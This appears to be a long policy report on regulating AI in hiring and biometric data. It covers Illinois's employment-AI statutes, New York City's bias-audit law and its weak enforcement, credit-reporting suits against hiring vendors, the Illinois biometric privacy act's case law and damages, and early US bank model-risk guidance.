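Colorado's insurance regulator required testing for discrimination before it had a test. New York City has a test for software that screens job applicants, and since July 2023 it has required employers to have their tools tested every year. But each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its software, and most of the employers that researchers checked had published no test results. Illinois started with a narrow law on AI in video interviews. Its rules now cover AI in almost every decision an employer makes about its workers, but they don't require any test.

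### From video interviews to all employment decisions

Some employers ask applicants to record video answers to set questions, then use AI to analyse the recordings. Illinois passed the first law on this practice, the Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, in August 2019. Since 2020 it has required employers to tell applicants about the AI in advance, explain how it works and which characteristics it evaluates, and get their consent, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Prohibits Discriminatory Artificial Intelligence in Employment Decisions* (2024). A separate Illinois law on biometric data covers any face scans.

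The state's second law, HB 3773, was introduced as a bill to stop employers who used predictive analytics from considering an applicant's race, or a zip code as a proxy for race (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status of HB 3773*, 2024). The version the governor signed in August 2024 was much broader. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0804* amends the state's Human Rights Act and took effect on 1 January 2026. An employer now breaks the law if it uses AI that "has the effect of" discriminating against a protected group, or if it uses zip codes as a proxy for one. It must also notify employees that it is using AI. These duties apply to recruitment, hiring, promotion, training, discipline, dismissal and the terms of employment.

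This is layering, since legislators left the 2019 act in place, but they did not copy its duties into the new rules. An applicant for a video interview can demand an explanation and refuse consent, while an applicant whose CV goes through a language model only has a right to be told. The older duties would have been hard to extend because an employer can hardly explain a chatbot's choices. The ban on discriminatory effects avoids this problem because it depends on who got the jobs, not on how the software works.

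The act is less clear about who must receive the notice. It requires notice to "an employee", and the Human Rights Act's definition of that word lists paid workers, apprentices and applicants for apprenticeships, but not ordinary job applicants. Legislators left the details to the Illinois Department of Human Rights, which published draft rules on 15 May 2026. Its *Notice of Proposed Amendments* (2026) would have added "prospective employees". It defined use of AI as any instance in which a system's output "influences or facilitates" a decision, and gave examples from scanning CVs for particular terms to scoring productivity for discipline.

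The draft exempted employers who use AI only to write a job posting, but it would have required a notice from those who use software to decide who sees the posting. Ball and Ramakrishnan's worst case for Texas included both uses. The people the software passed over would never have seen the posting, so they would have had little reason to look for a notice about it.

The Department withdrew the draft on 2 June, eighteen days after publishing it, and cancelled the public hearing. It cited a need to work with other state agencies, according to the National Law Review (2026). The statute still applies, so employers must give a notice, though nobody has settled what it must contain, as the law firm Seyfarth pointed out in *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026). *Illinois Department of Human Rights Withdraws Proposed AI in Employment Rules* (2026), an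 alert from the law firm Burke Warren, lists ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini among the tools that trigger the notice requirement.

The draft contains little evidence that the state had learned from its first law. Illinois agencies must list the studies and data behind a proposed rule, and the Department entered "None". It said the cost of compliance was unknown but not likely to be substantial.

### "Substantially assist or replace"

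New York City politicians first tried, with little success, to make the municipal government's own algorithms more transparent, and then turned to commercial software, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a field study of the first months of the city's hiring law. That law, *Local Law 144 of 2021*, forbids employers to screen people with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Employers must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

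Software counts as such a tool only if employers use it "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the final rule from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way. The first draft, from September 2022, had "overrule or modify". Because the final rule omits "or modify", a recruiter who moves a candidate from first place to fourth after seeing a score may well be outside the law. The final rule therefore covers fewer uses than the draft, but it covers more kinds of software because the DCWP dropped a condition about how developers refine their models.

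Suppose an employer bases its hiring decisions 40% on a tool's score, 30% on experience and 30% on a written test. The law covers the tool because its score counts for more than any other criterion. If the employer changes the weights to a third each, the tool no longer needs an audit, even though the same software is scoring the same applicants. Outsiders cannot see the weights. *Null Compliance* adds that an applicant could be scored by the same vendor's tool at two firms and have the law's protection at only one.

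A strict reading of the law would close part of this gap. The law covers screening at any stage, so a recruiter who opens only the fifty top-ranked CVs has arguably relied on the ranking alone to reject everyone else. But the employer also judges whether that is the case, and the law gives applicants no formal way to challenge the judgement.

The wording in Illinois leaves much less room, as a comparison shows.

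| | New York City | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that makes a prediction or classification | A machine-based system that infers how to generate outputs, expressly including generative AI |
| Output | "Simplified output", such as a score, tag, recommendation or ranking | "Predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" |
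| Influence on the decision | Sole basis, heaviest criterion, or used to overrule | No minimum in the statute |
| Decisions | Screening of applicants and of staff up for promotion | Recruitment through to dismissal, including terms of employment |
| Main duties | Yearly bias audit, published summary, notice | No discriminatory effect, no zip codes as a proxy, notice |

Illinois took its definition of AI almost word for word from the OECD's revised one, which lists "content" among the outputs of AI. That word matters when a recruiter asks a chatbot to summarise each CV in a paragraph and reads only the summaries. The summaries are clearly AI outputs under the Illinois definition, but in New York City they may not count as scores or recommendations. Yet a summary that leaves out an applicant's best job can hurt their chances as much as a low score. New York City's rule also covers only people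 who have applied for a specific position, so software that searches CV databases for people to approach needs no audit.

### What the audit counts

The city's test starts from the selection rate, the share of a group that the tool lets through. If 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women pass, the rates are 0.40 and 0.28. The impact ratio divides each group's rate by the highest rate:

0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70

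The auditor makes this calculation for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women.

Federal guidelines on employee selection have long included the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a practice may have a discriminatory effect and deserves investigation. Women in the example would have needed a pass rate of at least 32%. The rule does not account for sample size. With 100 people in each group, a gap at least as wide as the one in the example, in either direction, would occur by chance about seven times in a hundred even if the tool treated men and women alike. With 1,000 in each group, a gap that wide would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

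Many tools score people without passing or failing them. For these, the DCWP first proposed comparing groups' average scores. After public comments, it switched to comparing scoring rates, the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss differences in who gets interviewed. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the ratio of their scoring rates is 1.00. But if the employer interviews the ten highest scorers and nine are men, women are one-ninth as likely as men to get an interview. An auditor who treats the software as a scoring tool only has to report the ratio of 1.00.

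The law sets no pass mark, and the DCWP's guidance confirms that it requires no action on a bad result. In one DCWP example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and 25% of Asian women score above the median against 75% of Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

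The Local Law 144 audit also covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so it does not look for age bias. In 2023, the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) settled its first case of algorithmic hiring bias, which concerned software that rejected all older applicants.

Auditors may not guess anyone's race from a name or address. Colorado's draft insurance test does guess race this way, and the resulting mislabelling could hide a gap between racial groups. People who do not state their sex or race drop out of the calculation, and the employer need only publish how many there were. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the audits that *Null Compliance* examined, employers omitted a fifth of all ratios for this reason, mostly those for indigenous groups.

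### One model, many prompts

The city wrote its test for a product that a vendor builds once and sells to many employers. Auditors may pool results from all these employers, even if they hire for different kinds of jobs. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data, or if it has never used the tool before.

A general-purpose model weakens the reasoning behind pooling employers' data. One employer might tell the model to look for leadership potential, another to look for steady careers without gaps. Both use the same model, but applicants' chances also depend on the prompt and the cut-off. If 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women pass under the first prompt, and the figures are reversed under the second, each employer has an impact ratio of 0.70. In the pooled data, 68 of 200 men and 68 of 200 women pass, so the ratio is 1.00, and both employers can publish it. Any configurable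 tool can produce this result, but an employer can reconfigure a general-purpose model in a minute, at no cost, by writing a new prompt.

Prompts also change more often than audits happen. An audit is valid for a year, and neither the law nor the DCWP's rule defines when a changed tool becomes a new one that needs its own audit. An employer can rewrite its prompt the day after an audit, and the company behind the model can replace it with a newer version, perhaps without the employer noticing. Colorado's 2024 act, since repealed, would at least have required a new assessment.

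The impact ratio works better for general-purpose AI than most of the older tools do, because an auditor only needs to know who applied and who passed, not how the model works. If the ratio is calculated from one employer's own applicants, and the prompt and model stayed fixed, it measures what a rejected applicant would care about. A small employer will seldom have enough applicants for that, in which case the rule allows test data, for which the DCWP has set no standards. Test data could be useful with a language model, because an auditor can run thousands of invented CVs through the employer's actual prompt, but the rule doesn't require the auditor to use that prompt.

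### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits as a job seeker would. The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a list of 511. Most of the firms on the list had hired recent Cornell graduates, and the researchers had added some employers known to publish audits and some popular internship providers. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, the students spent up to half an hour per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask what they had missed.

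The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 267 employers with open jobs in New York accounted for 14 of the audits and 12 of the notices. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent by email. The sample also leans towards professional jobs, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or shops.

These figures do not show a compliance rate of 5%, because nobody knows how many employers needed an audit. An employer without one may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool does not "substantially assist", or may be breaking the law, and outsiders cannot tell which. The researchers call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to them, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One had stopped using such tools for New York jobs.

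The published results look suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools, perhaps most, fall short of that threshold, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post the results. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began. This doesn't prove that employers are hiding bad results, but they have a financial reason to. The study puts the theoretical maximum fine for not complying at $547,500 a year, and a federal discrimination case, in which a published ratio would be evidence, can cost far more.

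The federal part of that threat may have weakened since. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports a June 2026 federal memo arguing that enforcement based on unequal effects contradicts the main federal law against job discrimination. Private plaintiffs can still sue, and state law still applies.

*Null Compliance* recommends defining the tool by its purpose. This definition would cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, whatever weight the employer claims to give the result. It would remove employers' incentive to adjust that weight, but it would still not cover the chatbot's summaries.

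### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had enforced the AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025, and judged the enforcement ineffective. The DCWP had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data they used and the way employers posted the results.

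This comparison is a very direct measure of regulatory competence because two public bodies looked at the same cases. However, nobody has confirmed the 17 potential violations. The DCWP had the means to do better. It did not use its enforcement workbook, and although it had arranged to ask the city's technology office for help, it did so inconsistently.

The choice of companies was a more serious weakness than the reading of their reports. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. Inspecting these companies could reveal flawed audits, but not employers that had ignored the law.

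The DCWP relied on complaints about those employers and received few. The Comptroller's staff phoned the city's general helpline, 311, to see what happened to a complaint about a hiring tool. Three-quarters of the test calls never reached the DCWP. One caller was advised to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Even a working helpline would have helped little, because applicants rarely know that software rejected them, let alone how much weight it had in the decision.

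The DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had made it rely mostly on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints, more use of the technology office, and interviews and demonstrations of tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations itself, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. *Null Compliance* had interpreted the law as giving the DCWP no power to look for violations on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's staff concluded that it has this power and rarely uses it.

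Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has since become DCWP commissioner. The law firm Gibson Dunn described the agency as generally more aggressive in *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), but its examples concern consumer protection, not hiring. In August 2026, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still referred to "quiet enforcement activity" under Local Law 144 and warned employers not to take much comfort from it.

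Other lawmakers have borrowed from the law in the meantime. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) reuses its definition for a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, which returns the subject to municipal algorithms, where it began. Connecticut's SB 5, whose hiring provisions apply from October 2027, derives from laws such as New York's but drops the bias audit, the part of New York's model that produced numbers. It keeps notices, which applicants seldom found under New York's law, and requires them to be detailed. It also lets courts consider an employer's own bias testing as evidence in a discrimination case.

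### Hiring scores as credit reports

Plaintiffs are trying to apply the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 to the same software. The Act regulates companies that compile reports on people for lenders, landlords and employers. People have the right to see reports about them and dispute errors. If a hiring score counts as such a report, the Act's duties fall on the vendor as well as the employer, regardless of how much weight the employer gives the score. Applying the Act to hiring scores would be a case of conversion.

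The test case is *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, which two job applicants filed in a California state court on 20 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026), they allege that Eightfold, whose customers include Microsoft and Chevron, secretly compiles dossiers on applicants and rates their likelihood of success from 0 to 5. Their lawyers include Jenny Yang, a former chair of the EEOC. The suit claims that applicants never received the disclosures, or the chance to correct mistakes, that the statute guarantees. It does not claim that the scores are biased, according to National Law Review's *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026).

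The case had moved to federal court by April, when Eightfold asked the judge to dismiss it. The company argued that it is not a credit-reporting agency because it sells software that employers use internally to analyse information that applicants supply (MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026)). The outcome may depend largely on where the data come from. The complaint alleges that Eightfold gathers information from social media and other online sources, which is close to what a background-check company does. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, interpreted the act as covering algorithmic hiring scores, according to Built In, but after *Loper Bright* a court need not defer to that interpretation. Mills still listed the suit among the undecided tests of the law on 1 October 2026.

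*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether a vendor can itself be liable for discrimination. In June 2026 a federal judge let claims under California's employment discrimination law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from that state (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, 2026). New York City's law, by contrast, puts no duty on vendors.

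Even if the applicants win against Eightfold, the credit-reporting statute will suit some hiring tools better than others. The right to correct a file helps when a company has collected the wrong job history from the internet. It helps much less when an accurate CV is scored 2 out of 5, because the applicant cannot show that a prediction of success is false. And an employer that pastes CVs into a general-purpose chatbot closely resembles the customer in Eightfold's defence, which analyses for its own use what applicants sent in.

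## Biometric data under Illinois law

The job applicants suing Eightfold want a court to apply a 1970 statute to hiring software. Plaintiffs in Illinois have had far more success with the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which legislators wrote with fingerprint payments in mind. Workers and consumers have since used it against companies that run time clocks, photo apps, virtual make-up mirrors and face-search engines. By March 2026 they had filed more than 1,500 cases, according to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), whose Illinois chapter comes from lawyers who defend employers. No agency enforces the Act, and legislators did not amend it until 2024. It spread to new uses because companies launched new products and judges had to decide whether a few phrases in the Act covered them.

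### A bankrupt payment company

Pay By Touch let shoppers pay by pressing a finger to a reader linked to their bank account. The company filed for bankruptcy, and in March 2008 it stopped verifying payments. That May, State Representative Kathy Ryg told colleagues that a bankruptcy court had just approved the sale of the company's database, and that thousands of customers of Jewel-Osco, Shell and other chains were wondering what would happen to their data. Nobody spoke against the biometric privacy bill, according to the Illinois House of Representatives' *Transcription Debate* (2008), and the House passed it 113 to 0.

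According to the findings at the start of the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act*, legislators singled out biometric data because people can change a stolen social security number but not their fingerprints.

A company that holds biometric data must publish a written policy on how long it keeps the data. It must destroy the data once the company has achieved its original purpose for collecting it, or within three years of the company's last contact with the person, whichever comes first. Before collecting anything, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release. It may not sell the data, and may pass it on only with consent or in a few other cases, such as under a warrant. Any "person aggrieved" may sue and recover, "for each violation", $1,000 from a negligent company or $5,000 from a reckless one,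 or their actual losses if these are higher.

These duties apply to fingerprints, voiceprints, scans of the retina or iris, scans of hand or face geometry, and any information based on these that identifies a person, however the data are used. The Act excludes photographs and patients' data, and it exempts banks covered by federal privacy law, government bodies and government contractors.

The Act also created a 27-member committee to examine how state and local government used biometrics and to report before 1 January 2009. All members had to be appointed at least four months before the final report, but the Act took effect on 3 October 2008, less than three months before the deadline. The committee therefore could not have met the deadline under the Act's own rule. The section creating it expired on 1 January. A bill to re-create the committee died in March 2009, according to LegiScan's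 *IL HB0742* (2009).

### Fingerprints at work

Few people sued until January 2019, when the Illinois Supreme Court decided *Rosenbach v. Six Flags*. An amusement park had taken a 14-year-old's thumbprint for a season pass without the written notice and release the law requires. The court held that this violation was enough to make him "aggrieved", even though nobody had stolen or misused the print.

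Time clocks then became the most common target. Workers press a finger to a reader at the start and end of a shift, and perhaps around a break. Software turns the print into a string of numbers, called a template, and compares it with the one on file, which stops workers clocking in for absent friends. The statute's findings discuss only payments and security screening, but its text fitted time clocks well because it names fingerprints and defines the release an employee signs "as a condition of employment". That phrase also lets employers make signing compulsory, so workers learn about the scanning but have little choice about it.

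Responsibility was less clear, because employers usually buy the clocks from a vendor. In 2020 a federal judge let workers proceed against Kronos, a vendor, as well as their employers. Vendors never meet the workers, but their contracts can require employers to collect releases. *Rogers v. BNSF Railway* was the first of these cases to reach a jury. The railway blamed the contractor that ran the fingerprint gates at its yards, but the jury held the railway liable for 45,600 reckless violations, or $228 million at $5,000 each. The judge later threw out that sum because a jury had to decide the amount, and the railway settled for $75 million.

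Some workers lost their cases. In *Mosby v. Ingalls Memorial Hospital*, nurses had to scan a finger to open medicine cabinets. The Act excludes information that hospitals collect for "health care treatment, payment, or operations" under federal privacy law, and in 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that this exclusion covers nurses' fingerprints as well as patients' records. The court did not exclude all health workers' data, so hospital time clocks remained in dispute. Chambers also describes a split among trial courts over government contractors. Some judges exempt any company that held a public contract when it scanned its workers, while others ask whether the scanning had anything to do with the contract.

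### Faces, voices and training data

The statute's wording was harder to apply to Facebook's photo tagging. When a user uploaded a photo, the software measured features such as the distances between the eyes, nose and ears, compared the result with stored templates and suggested a name. Facebook pointed out that the Act excludes photographs, and that its definition of "biometric information" excludes anything derived from an excluded item, which seems to cover a template calculated from a photo. Federal judges replied that the template is itself a "scan of face geometry", which is on the Act's separate list of identifiers, where there is no exclusion for derived data. The judge in Facebook's case also thought that legislators had meant paper prints when they excluded photographs. This reading is defensible, though probably no legislator had considered it when voting in 2008.

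Facebook settled in 2020, raising its offer from $550 million to $650 million after the judge questioned the amount. Nearly 1.6 million people filed claims, each worth at least $345. Clayton Zellmer, who had never joined Facebook but appeared in friends' photos, sued separately and lost. Facebook's software calculated a "face signature" for every face it detected and discarded the signature if it found no match. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that these signatures could not identify anyone and so fell outside the Act. But it rejected the lower court's view that requiring consent from non-users would be unreasonable.

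Virtual try-on tools map a shopper's face through a phone or laptop camera and draw glasses or lipstick on it. Christian Dior customers lost their case in 2023 because a federal judge counted sunglasses as medical devices, which made the shoppers patients under the health exclusion. That exclusion does not cover lipstick, and another judge had allowed a claim over Estée Lauder's make-up tool in 2022. In 2024, however, a judge dismissed a similar claim against the same company because the plaintiffs had not alleged that it could use the scans to identify them. Whether a company can identify the people it scans matters more than the product, because a tool that maps a face only to place lipstick presents little of the danger that worried legislators after Pay By Touch.

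Clearview AI copied billions of photos from the web, made a template of each face and sold the search engine to police forces and companies. The Act's definitions fitted this closely, but its consent rule did not, because Clearview has no contact with the people in its database. For such a company, the rule works as a ban. The ACLU of Illinois' *Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA)* (2025) defends that result, since the Act makes it unlawful for companies to identify and track people by their faces without consent. Clearview argued that the First Amendment protected its work, but a Cook County judge refused to dismiss the ACLU's suit in 2021. Under the settlement a year later, Clearview stopped selling the database to most private companies nationwide. It also had to let Illinois residents opt out by sending it a photo.

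The Act covers voiceprints, and a recording of speech is not necessarily a voiceprint. In *Carpenter v. McDonald's*, a customer alleged that drive-through ordering software measured pitch, volume and other features of his voice, and in 2022 a judge found it plausible that this produced a voiceprint. Software that only turns speech into text would presumably fall outside the Act, but software that labels who said what comes much closer to being covered. In December 2025, a participant in an online meeting sued Fireflies, a transcription service, over this kind of labelling.

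The main dispute over AI training data concerned *Diversity in Faces*, a set of about a million photos from the website Flickr that IBM published in 2019 with measurements of each face. IBM meant it to help developers make face recognition less biased. Illinois residents in the photos sued IBM, along with Microsoft and Amazon, which had downloaded the set. A judge let the main claims against IBM proceed. The claims against Microsoft and Amazon failed in 2022 because the Act does not apply outside Illinois, and the judge in those cases found that almost nothing relevant had happened in the state.

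The Act is even harder to apply to general-purpose models. IBM had measured the faces, but a model can learn from ordinary photos without a list of measurements, so a developer can argue that there was no "scan of face geometry", even if the finished model can recognise people. If the Act does apply, its duties are hard to meet. The notice must state a specific purpose, but general-purpose models are built for uses that nobody has fixed in advance. A developer can delete the photos after three years, but it has no reliable way to remove what the model learned from them.

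### What a scan costs

The Act promises damages "for each violation" without explaining what one violation is. Suppose a worker scans a finger four times a day for 250 days:

4 × 250 × $1,000 = $1,000,000

If the law counts one violation per person, the same worker can claim $1,000. The clause produces very different results for other uses, as these figures for negligent violations show.

| | Counted per scan | Counted per person |
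|---|---|---|
| Shopper who pays by finger once a week for a year | $52,000 | $1,000 |
| Worker who scans four times a day for 250 days | $1 million | $1,000 |
| 9,500 such workers | $9.5 billion | $9.5 million |
| Stranger whose photo a company scans once | $1,000 | $1,000 |

In *Cothron v. White Castle*, decided in February 2023, the Illinois Supreme Court held by four votes to three that a new claim arises under the Act with every scan and every transmission. Latrina Cothron, a White Castle manager, had scanned her finger to open her pay records and a work computer, and the company had not obtained her consent as the Act requires. The majority relied on dictionary meanings, according to the Federalist Society's *Biometric Privacy Ruling at Illinois Supreme Court Could Cost White Castle Billions*. It read "collect" as to receive or gather and "capture" as to take or seize, and reasoned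 that a company can do either more than once. The dissenting judges thought that a worker loses control of a fingerprint only once, when the employer first takes it. Two weeks earlier the court had given plaintiffs five years to sue, so a single worker's claims could in theory reach $5 million.

White Castle estimated that claims from up to 9,500 current and former workers might exceed $17 billion, according to Business Law Today's *That's a Super-Sized Sack of Sliders*. The estimate is plausible, though the company had every reason to make it high. It comes to about $1.8 million a worker, or 1,800 scans at $1,000 each, which a worker scanning four times a day would reach in less than two years. The majority said that trial judges may award less and that legislators had not intended the "financial destruction of a business", and it asked the legislature to clarify the law. White Castle later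 settled for about $9.4 million, roughly $1,000 a worker before legal fees.

Legislators responded in 2024 by amending the law so that when a company repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method, it commits one violation, with at most one recovery. The amendment also accepts electronic signatures as consent. It passed the House by 81 to 30 and the Senate by 46 to 13, according to Biometric Update's *Limit to accrual of biometric data privacy violation penalties a step away*. Lawyers anticipated the deadline, and NPR Illinois (2024) reported a rise in filings between the May vote and the end of July.

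The cap of one payment per person applies separately to collecting and to disclosing data, and for disclosure it applies separately to each recipient. An employer that takes prints without consent and sends them to two vendors could still owe three payments per worker.

Legislators did not specify whether the cap covered lawsuits already under way. Under Illinois law, a change to remedies applies to pending cases, but a change to substantive rights does not. On 1 April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, ruled in *Clay v. Union Pacific* that the cap does apply to pending cases. According to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026), the court reasoned that the amendment changed the section on damages but not the one on companies' duties, and that plaintiffs were never guaranteed a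 sum because awards are discretionary. At the hearing, one judge had said that "billions of dollars of consequences turn on how we label the change", according to Law360's *Reginald Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*.

Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* warned that state courts need not follow the Seventh Circuit and that Illinois appeal courts had not yet addressed the question. It also noted that federal courts hear many state-law claims only if enough money is at stake, and a $1,000 claim may not qualify where a $1 million claim did. By shrinking claims, the ruling that helps employers in federal court could leave some of them in state court, where it is not binding.

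### Who learns when private suits do the enforcing

Lawsuits have shown companies that a template made from a photo can count as biometric data, that data which cannot identify anyone probably doesn't, and that they need consent even if no harm follows. Judges published their reasoning, whereas Colorado's insurers report to their regulator in confidence. Some companies also changed their practices. Facebook announced in November 2021 that it would shut down its face recognition system and delete more than a billion people's templates. The $650 million settlement was surely one of several pressures behind that decision. When Google released an app feature in 2018 that matched selfies to paintings, it left out Illinois, which spared it the lawsuits but did not make the feature any safer for people elsewhere.

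A public enforcer might have done less. Texas has a similar law that only its attorney general can enforce. The current version dates from 2009, but the office did not bring a case under it until 2022, when it sued Meta, Facebook's parent. Meta later agreed to pay $1.4 billion.

Still, no public body in Illinois has become better at judging biometric systems. Nobody inspects them, sets security standards or collects reports of breaches, and no official has a test method to reuse on the next product. Judges learn how a particular system works, as the Ninth Circuit did with face signatures, but then the case ends and another judge starts again. Most large cases settle before anyone tests the technical evidence at trial. In one of the time-clock suits behind the *Clay* ruling, the trial judge first held that the 2024 cap covered pending cases, held the opposite a few months later and was then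 overruled. Only the lawyers on both sides have built up lasting expertise.

Private plaintiffs also sue where they can recover the most money. Until 2024, a secure time clock could generate a thousand violations per worker per year, while Clearview's copying of a stranger's photo might generate one. Employers also keep lists of the people they scanned, which makes it easy to assemble a class action. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so in 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement giving the people in its database a 23% stake in the company. The 2024 amendment removed the worst of this distortion, but damages now depend on the number of people affected, so a worker whose print never left the clock can still claim the same $1,000 as someone whose face data is for sale.

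The Institute for Legal Reform (2026), a business lobby, complains that the courts have encouraged "no-injury lawsuits". That is a fair objection to the per-scan awards but a weaker one to the right to sue, because a stolen biometric template cannot be replaced by the time it causes provable harm. A better criticism is that most of the suits concerned missing notices and releases, which an employer can fix with a form while still storing the data badly, though the Act separately requires reasonable security. The 2024 amendment comes closest to a revision based on experience, but legislators were reacting to the size of companies' liabilities, not to anything they had learned about how companies protect the data.

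### An exemption for AI training?

The next changes may come through a bill on data centres. The Real Deal's *AI giants warn Illinois privacy law could push data centers* (2026) reported that AI companies told Illinois legislators in early 2026 that the Act was driving investment away. Indiana had 37 large projects planned or under way, compared with five in Illinois. These figures do not isolate the Act's effect, since suburbs such as Naperville were rejecting data centres for other reasons. But the industry's fear has some legal basis, because Microsoft and Amazon avoided liability over the *Diversity in Faces* dataset on the grounds that their work had happened outside Illinois, and training a model in the state would weaken that defence.

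*BIPA Changes Emerge as Key Issue in Illinois Data Center Debate* (2026), an August summary by ISACo, an association of Illinois counties, reports that construction unions wanted enforcement to concentrate on misuse or disclosure, such as data breaches. Labour representatives also suggested a looser standard for AI modelling that would keep the consent rules for employers. The ACLU of Illinois replied that collecting the data without permission is itself the harm, and privacy advocates asked how far an AI exemption might grow as the technology changes. Ann Williams, who chairs the House Executive Committee, thought it more workable to protect data centres that only store or transmit customers' data. That would fix a real problem, since an operator may not know that a customer's files contain faces and cannot ask permission from people it has never heard of. An Illinois appeal court has already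 reasoned similarly about a different product, holding that Apple does not possess the face and fingerprint data that stay on customers' own devices, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *2023 Case Report* (2023).

A separate bill, SB 3122, would go much further. It would exempt biometric time clocks and locks, drop the consent requirement for security uses, and give companies 30 days to fix a violation before anyone can claim statutory damages. The Act would also no longer cover any identifier that a company has converted into numbers from which nobody can recreate the original. Most matching systems store numerical templates, so many companies would claim this exclusion. People with whom a company has no "knowing contact" would no longer count as persons under the Act, so strangers in a scraped database would have no claim.

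Legislators did not agree on the data-centre bill in their autumn session. Doughterty (2026), in *Data center inaction*, reported on 2 December that negotiations had broken down but would continue. Gopal (2026), in *Negotiations Over Illinois Data Center Regulations Stall*, described the outgoing legislature's January session as the last chance to pass the bill.

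## Model-risk guidance for American banks

American banks have federal examiners who visit regularly and can ask how a piece of software works, whereas nobody in Illinois inspects the fingerprint readers and face-search engines that the state's biometric law covers. The examiners' guidance on statistical models began with credit scores in 1997. Supervisors extended it to nearly all bank models in 2011 and explained in 2021 how it applied to software that looks for money laundering. Companies outside banking borrowed it as a template for managing AI. In April 2026 supervisors replaced the guidance and deliberately left out generative AI, meaning systems, such as chatbots, that produce text, images or code.

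### From credit scores to every bank model

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, warned them in May 1997 about credit-scoring models, which rank loan applicants by how likely they are to repay. Over several months, its examiners had found banks misusing these models (OCC, 1997). Some banks had applied models to products, applicants or regions they were not developed for, without checking that the models still worked. Staff lacked the training to monitor the models, loan officers overrode the scores too often, and some models used characteristics that might discriminate. The OCC told banks to use each model only for its intended purpose, validate it regularly and track overrides. Each instruction addressed a fault that examiners had seen, which is good evidence of regulatory competence.

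The OCC set out general principles for validating models in 2000. At a workshop on credit models six years later, the OCC (2006) discussed how banks had begun to apply scores to whole loan portfolios as well as to individual applicants. Some banks were also preparing to use scores to calculate the capital they must hold against losses. An error in a capital model is more serious than misjudging an applicant, which costs the bank one loan, because it can leave the whole bank short of money in a recession.

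In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued guidance on all bank models, known as SR 11-7 after the Federal Reserve's numbering. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017. The guidance covered quantitative methods that used statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into estimates. Whether it applied therefore depended on the owner's sector and the kind of method, while the bank's use of the model affected only how much scrutiny it deserved.

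The guidance mainly required banks to keep an inventory of their models, have people independent of the developers validate them, and subject them to "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve defined this in its covering letter as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and get it changed. Effective challenge depends on "incentives, competence, and influence". An analyst whose bonus depends on a model's launch lacks the incentive to challenge it, and a junior validator whom the traders ignore lacks the influence.

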